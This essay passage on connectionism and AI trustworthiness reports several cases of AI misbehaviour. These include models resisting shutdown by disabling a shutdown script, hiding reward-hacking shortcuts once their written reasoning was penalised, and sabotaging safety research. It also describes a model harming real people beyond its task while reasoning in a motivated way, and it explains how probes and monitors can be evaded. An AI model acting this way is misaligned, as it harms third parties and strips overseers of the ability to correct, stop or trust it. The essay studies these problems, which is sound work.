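Paul Smolensky found a way to put the structure into a distributed pattern. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gives each item a pattern and each role a pattern, and combines them by multiplication. Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Adding the patterns for John and Mary gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. The network instead multiplies every number in the person's pattern by every number in the role's pattern, and then adds the results:

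John as lover: (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary as loved one: (3, −3, 1, −1)

John loves Mary: (4, −2, 3, 1)

Swapping the roles gives (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two thoughts now have different patterns. The lover can be recovered from (4, −2, 3, 1) by multiplying each pair of numbers by (1, 1), adding, and halving the result. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John's pattern. Using (1, −1) instead gives 3 and 1, which is Mary's. A network that can form one of these thoughts can therefore form the other. But because each role's pattern has only two numbers, a third role would have to overlap with the others, making the recovered patterns less accurate.

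Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) answered in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that if connectionism can't account for systematicity, it isn't an adequate theory of thought. They argued that if it does so with processes that respond to the parts of a representation, the network merely implements a symbolic system, and that system explains the systematicity.

Smolensky replied that the parts of a representation can affect what the network does without appearing separately. David Chalmers gave an example in 1990 with a network that turned active sentences into passive ones by working directly on a compressed pattern for the whole sentence. It also worked on sentences that were not in its training data.

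Fodor and McLaughlin objected that engineers can train a network to be systematic, but can just as easily train it to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so its systematicity is an accident. But a programmer can also write symbolic rules that accept only one of the two sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither kind of architecture guarantees systematicity without further assumptions. That seems right, and it weakens the argument considerably, because the original complaint was that symbols can explain systematicity and networks can't.

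For an engineer, it matters less whether a network "merely implements" symbols than whether it handles new combinations correctly after ordinary training.

### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether recurrent networks could apply what they had learned to new commands. They wrote a small language called SCAN, in which 13 words form 20,910 commands, each corresponding to one series of actions. "Jump left", for example, means turn left and then jump, and "walk twice" means walk and then walk again. They trained the networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

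| Commands held back for the test | Best result |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

After training on only 4% of the commands, the best overall design still got about 93% of the others right, so the networks were evidently doing more than memorising. But the parts of those new commands had usually appeared in similar combinations during training. When "jump" had appeared only by itself, the networks could not use it in "jump twice", even though they had seen "walk twice" and "run twice". "Turn left" was much easier, probably because the network had already produced left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left".

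The networks failed on long commands partly because they stopped producing actions at the wrong time. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. The remaining errors still increased with length, although the rules were the same for commands of every length.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned how much to conclude from this, arguing that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements of words they had already seen in many combinations. The networks generalised considerably more, but still didn't apply the rules consistently. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a large improvement on "jump" from a network that processes word meaning separately from word order.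 Convolutional networks, which process several neighbouring words at once, also did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

### Training a network to combine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) later changed the training but kept a standard network, the transformer, which is also the basis of language models. Each training exercise used a new miniature language with its own rules. The network was given a few example instructions with their meanings and had to interpret another instruction. Because the language changed each time, memorising any one language was useless, and the network could improve only by learning how to work out the meanings of words and combine them.

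The team gave 25 people a similar task with invented words and coloured circles. After 14 examples, people gave the systematic answer 80.7% of the time. The network, with its weights now fixed, did so 82.4% of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. A version of the method also had an error rate below 1% on the "jump" test.

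During training, the researchers mixed in typical human mistakes at about the human rate, so the network's similar mistakes are weak evidence that it reasons as people do. The benchmark tests it passed involved new words in familiar kinds of sentence, and it still failed SCAN's test of longer sequences.

Lake and Baroni say that they have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They have shown that an ordinary network can be as systematic as people are in such a task. Fodor and McLaughlin could correctly reply that the network's systematicity came from its training, but the same may be true of people, who practise combining words from infancy. The human results also weaken the first premise of the original argument, because people gave an unsystematic answer about one time in five. Any theory that makes systematicity inevitable would have to explain those answers.

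### Where language models stand

A language model's training text contains many kinds of small tasks, many of them with examples followed by a new case. This resembles Lake and Baroni's exercises, though nobody designed the text for that purpose. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a language model 14 examples that showed how to break a SCAN command into shorter ones and solve them in order. With no further training, the model got 99.7% of the long commands right. SCAN in its original form is no longer very hard, at least for a model that writes out the intermediate steps.

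Language models also sometimes fail to reverse a fact they have learned, as if they had memorized it from a phrase book. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A system that stored the fact as a relation between two people should be able to answer both questions. This isn't quite a failure of systematicity, because both questions are about the same fact. Models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt, but are much less reliable with facts stored in their weights during training.

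*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested models that reason at length before answering. The models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg, but failed completely on larger ones. Critics replied that some of the other puzzles had no solution, and that models which couldn't list every move could write a short program to do it. Length alone explains much of the failure. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and small errors accumulate, as they do for a planner, so a model that fails might still have learned the rule.

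*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that deep networks often have a real but "fractured" understanding. On this account, a network understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks many networks meet this standard, but that their competence is usually spread over fragments that each work locally, and seldom rests on a few general principles. This fits the Othello and taxi results well. Freeborn leaves language models for later because they raise the further questions of whether they understand language and, if so, whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

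### What the mathematical results show

Unsolved problems are the hardest test of whether learned patterns hold in unfamiliar situations. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

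These results show that AI systems can do more than match patterns, if "pattern matching" means finding a stored answer that resembles the question. No training text contained the proofs. Some of the ideas may have come from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up a method after hearing of his unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI denies this. Even with a borrowed method, a system still has to work through a long argument in which every step must be right.

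The systems also solve problems that a single counterexample cannot settle. djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The systems may well be "pattern matching" in the sense of recombining patterns of argument in new ways, but that is no longer much of a criticism, since a good deal of human mathematics could be described in the same words. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that networks couldn't do this sort of thing without implementing symbols. One could argue that networks now do implement them, since the models write their steps in mathematical notation and ordinary software checks many of the proofs. According to the Internet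 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen had similarly suggested that a human mind might reason logically by working with symbols on paper, without having a symbolic system inside it.

The results are weaker evidence of how reliable a single answer is. If one attempt in 1,000 gives a valid proof, 10,000 independent attempts are almost certain to include at least one, and a proof checker can reject the invalid ones. A courier at an unfamiliar junction gets one attempt and has no checker. Mathematics is also unusual in that its rules stay the same when the problem is new, whereas a closed bridge changes which routes the courier can take. Results are more mixed on work that is harder to check. Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task from its own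 work, and that the models tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues used a model-free method to train an agent to play the game. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right. The agent became very good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

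"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so no error signal could favour one over the other. Which one the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to pick up. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had described this problem in 1988, pointing out that training examples can fit two definitions of a type equally well. The theorem on robust agents doesn't cover this agent, because it applies to agents that cope with a wide range of changes, and this one had never had to do so.

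When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small percentage of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often. But they could do this only because they already knew to separate the coin from its usual location.

An explicit world model wouldn't have solved the problem by itself. A planner with a perfect model of the game could predict that running right leads past the coin and to the wall, but it would still need to learn which of these outcomes earns the reward. If it learned that from the same levels, both explanations would still fit the training data.

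### A Go program with perfect rules

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but amateurs could easily beat it.

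The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group with a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A player of that strength would normally have no chance against KataGo. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs.

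KataGo searches ahead using the exact rules of Go, so its transition model is explicit and never wrong. But it can't search to the end of the game. If it considered only three moves at each turn, searching 10 million positions would take it about 15 moves ahead, and many games last more than 200. Where the search stops, a trained network estimates who is winning. The network's estimates were wrong for rings, so the search correctly predicted which positions the moves would lead to but relied on wrong estimates of who was winning in them. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of the time.

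This result challenges the view that an explicit world model is enough to prevent the failures of learned patterns. KataGo's world model was perfect, but the program also used a learned judgement, which was mistaken. The result doesn't refute proposals such as that of Dalrymple and colleagues, who want a proof that a plan is safe, because KataGo doesn't prove its judgements. But most systems that plan in a complicated world will also have to stop searching at some point and estimate the rest.

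In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already applied, was extra training on positions from the attack. The second was repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other. The third was a program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

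Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The extra training had apparently improved KataGo's play against many particular rings without giving it the general rule that a ring is as easy to lose as any other surrounded group, which a beginner can understand from one sentence. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, even though KataGo plays better than any person. People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost to this trick would be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo can keep losing the same way because its weights don't change between games.

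## Whether such systems can be trusted: goals, correction and checking

A dispatcher who hires a courier wants to know whether she gets her facts right, whether she is trying to do the job he gave her, and whether he can check on her and stop her. A courier may do well on one of these tests and badly on another, for example if she knows every street but steals parcels, or if she often gets lost but does little harm because she answers her radio. The same applies to AI systems, and an explicit world model helps with some of these tests much more than others.

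### Getting the facts right

Language models sometimes state a plausible falsehood with complete confidence, which researchers call a hallucination. Gary Marcus blames the lack of a world model. He argues that a language model keeps no separate record of each person or thing that it could look up and correct, so it mixes up facts about people who appear in similar text. In one of his examples, a chatbot described the actor Harry Shearer as British. Shearer comes from Los Angeles, and plenty of easily available text has this right.

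Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the blame on statistics and on the way developers grade their models. Most of the team work at OpenAI. They start with a simpler task than writing, which is to sort plausible statements into true and false. Anyone can use a language model for this by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

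error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ

The sorting test has equal numbers of true and false statements. The term δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. Learning to predict text keeps δ small, because a consistently overconfident model could improve its predictions just by scaling its probabilities down.

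Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday, which its training text never mentions, and the text always answers such questions with a date. The model can't infer the birthday from anything else about the stranger, so it can't tell true birthdays from false ones better than chance, and its error rate at sorting them is 0.5. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so its error rate when answering is at least 1 − 1/364 − δ. Since δ is small for a well-calibrated model, such a model will almost always give a wrong date.

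Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such questions come up using a method that Alan Turing devised. The share of facts in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new to the sample. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the number of statements grows, so the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million statements and about 18% with 100 million.

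This proof doesn't depend on how the model works inside. A system with a perfect map of the city and a full understanding of physics would be no better at guessing a stranger's birthday, so the lack of a world model can't fully explain hallucination.

But the theorem doesn't explain the mistake about Shearer, whose birthplace appears in many texts. Kalai and colleagues say that large models seldom get such frequently repeated facts wrong. They also list "poor models" as a separate cause of errors. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks of several letters, which makes the letters hard to count. A related model that reasons at length spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. DeepSeek-V3 failed because it had no usable representation of the letters it was asked about,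 which is roughly what Marcus means.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training because most tests reward guessing. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know, so developers who train for high scores are training their models to guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 95% it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

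The remedy assumes that a model can tell how sure it is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also describes a proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could easily avoid hallucinating by looking up answers in a fixed database, using a calculator for sums, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

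That reply supports Marcus, perhaps more than intended. The database is an explicit store of facts, and it works because an entry is either there or missing, while a network gives every answer some probability. So Marcus seems to be wrong about the main cause of hallucination but partly right about the cure. An explicit store still repeats any mistake someone types into it, as Cyc would about the language of Vitoria.

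### Harm that nobody programmed

A system with accurate knowledge can still use it for something nobody wanted. Monica Anderson denies that this is much of a danger, arguing that people have to program malevolent behaviour in on purpose. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues tested something close to this claim in 2025. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples were about ethics, people or AI.

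Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. For comparison, they trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for teaching a computer security class. That model hardly ever gave such answers. Since the code was identical, the difference apparently came from what the code implied about its writer.

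The researchers supplied only flawed code, and the other harmful behaviour came from the network. This weakens a reply Anderson could make, that people put the harm in by deliberately choosing bad examples. Developers can also teach a model bad behaviour by accident. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. When it learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in general, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research about 12% of the time, though nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

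Connectionism suggests why this happens. A network that learns something about horses changes connections it also uses for donkeys, and a bad habit can spread through shared connections just as a useful one can. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some evidence of this. The narrow training shifted the network's internal activity in fairly similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions. The original model's activity in response to a question also helped predict how misaligned the answer would be after training. They varied the training schedule to look for a network that had learned the narrow task just as well without the wider damage, but found no strong example.

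The damage affected some questions far more than others, so a developer who tested such a model on only a few topics might easily miss it. These experiments refute the claim that harmful behaviour has to be programmed in, at least for language models. They don't show that training usually produces harmful behaviour, and the comparison run suggests that small changes to the data can prevent such behaviour.

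### Knowing and acting

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. During the exercise, the model took harmful actions against real people who were not part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on and some of the usual safeguards switched off.

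The model had described its main target as a simulated person, so it might simply have been mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the situation in a simulator. A long task involves more text than a model can handle at once, so the model works from a summary of its progress so far. The team added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue the task, and separately asked it whether continuing would do harm.

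After about four additions, the model usually answered that the act would harm a real person and was outside its task. But with all 16 additions, it still went ahead in every run the researchers observed. When they also explicitly told it not to, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often went ahead with acts they had called harmful, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on the wording of the question.

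The result separates a model's prediction of harm, *p*(harm | situation, action), from its policy, which people tend to confuse. The prediction is part of a world model, and it can be accurate even when the policy doesn't use it. Rats showed a similar gap when they kept pressing the lever for pellets they had learned to dislike. The chess networks did too, when they made illegal moves even though probes read the board correctly. Questions that test a system's knowledge are therefore a poor test of how it will act.

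It is unclear whether the model had the prediction available while it was acting, because a direct question may prompt a calculation that the task doesn't. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs in which it went ahead contained written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this without details of the training.

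When the model did consider whether its target was real, it often argued badly. It treated observations as evidence that the person was simulated even when they fit a real person equally well, and all the clearly invalid arguments the team found led to the conclusion that let the task continue. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and thinks that training which favours finishing tasks may be the cause. Later Anthropic models went ahead much less often in a larger set of simulated tests. But these models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the team can't tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

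The lesson for defenders of explicit world models is that a system must not only have an accurate model but also use it when choosing what to do. LeCun's design would force the system to do this, since the planner scores every predicted state before acting. The result raises a different problem for Anderson, because even if a network fully understands that people would object, that understanding may have no effect on what it does.

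### When a penalty hides the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. This is the closest most such systems come to the route the courier radios to her dispatcher. Developers may be tempted to penalise a model when its written reasoning shows bad intentions.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the training run, features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to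 36.4%. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, so someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

If those features tracked the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to mention them less often. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The direction of the change is expected, because the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

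The engineer Ali Minai thinks that people will have to settle for imperfect behaviour. In Minai (2025), *Bounded Alignment*, he argues that a generally intelligent agent needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, and that these same abilities allow it to deceive and disobey. He would expect no more of it than of well-behaved people and trained animals, whose behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone. This comparison leaves out scale, because a system that makes a million decisions a day and behaves acceptably in 99.99% of them still behaves unacceptably 100 times a day. An agent that can deceive also won't necessarily do so. Still, Minai gives a good reason to expect some failures, which makes it more important that people can stop the system when they see it fail.

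### Interrupting an agent that learns

Adding an off switch to a robot is easy, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the harder problem of training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid deactivation. An agent that learns from reward may earn less when people interrupt it, and so start to avoid situations where this happens.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside to fetch a box for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, even though its owners wanted it to fetch the boxes and shut it down only to protect it from the rain.

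The solution has two parts. People must first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to stop. Suppose the robot has two actions outside, "carry the box", worth 1, and "stop", worth 0. It rains half the time, and then the button forces the robot to stop. Its records should show that it chose "stop" at those times. If they showed that it had tried to carry the box and got nothing, any method would learn that carrying is worth only 0.5.

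The other part depends on the learning rule. A forced stop lowers SARSA's score for going outside but not Q-learning's, because only SARSA learns from the action actually performed. With each trip treated as a separate round and no discount for delay, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Action outside that the update uses | Score for going outside | Robot learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | 1 | Go outside |
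| SARSA | The one performed, even if forced | 0.5 | Stay inside |
| Modified SARSA | The one its own policy picks | 1, once it stops exploring | Go outside |

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again, however often people interrupt it during learning. They proved that Q-learning meets this definition, that ordinary SARSA does not, and that SARSA does after the small change in the table. Interruptions do not affect a Q-learner's final scores, so it has no incentive to disable the button.

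The proof requires an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that people always stop at the same place can never learn what lies beyond it, so the stop button has to fail sometimes. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press on the agent's *n*th visit to a state works with probability 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *c* is a number between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1, the button works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit and 99% of the time on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable early on but slows learning. Few people would want this schedule for a dangerous machine, but they could use it in a simulator.

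An agent with an explicit world model can still be safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run that planner, but it is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped.

None of this covers today's agents built on language models. They meet a practically unlimited variety of situations, most of them only once, so they can't try every action in each one. Developers usually adjust them with methods that change the policy directly, such as Proximal Policy Optimization, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safe. More fundamentally, these agents can resist interruptions without learning from them. Their weights are normally fixed while people use them, but they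 can work out from their instructions that a shutdown would leave the task unfinished. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. The agent acts as if it will never be interrupted, so it doesn't prepare for interruptions. If its owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, it may be halfway through something dangerous to leave unfinished. Orseau and Armstrong think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

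### A shield around a model-free learner

A shield automatically checks each of a system's actions against an explicit model and blocks those that could lead to harm, so a person doesn't have to notice the danger in time. The learner itself can remain entirely model-free. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues developed the idea for reinforcement learning in a 2018 paper. The shield resembles, on a smaller scale, the checker in proposals for guaranteed safe AI.

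Suppose a delivery robot has learned its way around the courier's city by Q-learning, and the city then closes the bridge. The quickest route to the market used to run from the fountain up to a hilltop, down a steep street and across the bridge. The steep street is too slippery for the robot to be sure of stopping. Its engineers give the shield a list of where each action might lead:

| Place | Action | Where it might lead | Robot's score | Shield |
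|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fountain | Turn left | Market, by a slow road | 6 | Allows |
| Fountain | Turn right | Hilltop | 7.2 | Allows |
| Hilltop | Go down the steep street | Steep street | 8 | Blocks |
| Hilltop | Follow the ridge | Market, by a long detour | 5 | Allows |
| Steep street | Brake | Steep street or bridge | 3 | Blocks |
| Steep street | Ride on | Bridge | 9 | Blocks |

The shield works backwards from the danger. It first marks the bridge as unsafe, then checks for places where every action might lead to a marked place. The steep street is one, because even braking there might fail, so the shield marks it too and checks again. The hilltop has one action, following the ridge, that leads to neither marked place, so the hilltop is safe and the process ends. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked place.

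At the hilltop, the robot's highest score is 8, for the steep street. The shield blocks that action and lets the robot take the next best one, following the ridge. A rule that blocked only the last step onto the bridge would have come too late. The shield needed no information about rewards, how the robot calculates its scores, or how likely the brakes are to fail. It would work just as well if a large neural network replaced the table.

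The property that makes Q-learning interruptible also keeps the robot from learning to avoid the shield. Its score for turning right at the fountain is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is based on the best action at the hilltop, even though the shield always blocks that action. Turning left scores only 6, so the robot will keep climbing the hill, meeting the shield and taking the detour. If its engineers change the formula to count only the actions that the shield allows, the score for turning right falls to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the robot turns left. Engineers therefore have to decide whether an intervention is one the robot should ignore, such as once being carried in from the rain, or one it should learn from, such as the closure of a bridge.

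The shield's list can go out of date, like the dispatcher's map, and a list that guards against too much can block every useful action. The shield also needs accurate data on the robot's position. If a faulty sensor places the robot at the hilltop when it is already on the steep street, the shield acts too late. Shields suit dangers that people can describe in terms of a few states, such as collisions, overheating or an empty battery, but they don't suit harmful advice from a chatbot, because nobody can list the states in which that advice would do someone serious harm.

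Crude shields can still be useful for language models. Blocking all of a computer's connections to the outside world doesn't require working out which messages are harmful, and it works whatever the model believes about its targets. Järviniemi and colleagues call it essential to harden test environments so that a model can't act outside them even if it tries. But blocking every connection also rules out most of the jobs people want agents for, such as booking a train or fixing a public website.

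### Reading the network's own model instead

Where nobody can write the model down, people might read the one the network has already learned. Before each action, a probe could check the network's internal activity for "the bridge is closed" or "this will hurt someone", and a program could stop the action if the probe found either. This would take far less work than writing a model by hand and could cover anything the network has learned about. It also targets the failure in the AISI tests, where an AI model had the relevant knowledge, or could produce it when asked, but didn't act on it.

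Some probes of this kind work fairly well. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple probes caught 95–99% of a Llama model's deceptive answers in their tests, with the threshold set so that they wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary answers. That may not be good enough when deception is rare. If 100 out of a million answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Roughly one alarm in 100 would be genuine, so people would need a second, more careful check on the flagged answers.

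A more basic weakness is that the probe shares the network's mistakes. Suppose a robot proposes to cross a closed bridge on one trip in 100, and a separate shield misses a closure one time in 100. If the two errors are independent, the robot gets onto the bridge on one trip in 10,000. But if the robot proposes to cross because its network represents the bridge as open, a probe that reads the network correctly will also report that the bridge is open, so it won't catch the error. In the AISI tests, before the team had added much information, the model often answered that its target was simulated. A checker that relied on those answers would have let it continue.

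Probing is therefore more useful when a network acts badly despite having learned an accurate model of the situation than when its model is wrong, and learned models tend to be least reliable in unusual situations. A written shield covers only a few dangers, but it doesn't depend on the network's model. The two can be used together, with a shield for the dangers that people can describe and probes as an extra alarm for the rest.

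A probe may become unreliable if developers train against it. A network that loses reward whenever a probe detects a harmful intention can stop having the intention or start representing it in a way the probe misses. Similarly, the model in Google's training run could stop taking shortcuts or stop mentioning them. Google responded by avoiding penalties for what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who also avoid training against probes can rely on them for longer, but they give up the most direct way of training out whatever the probes detect.
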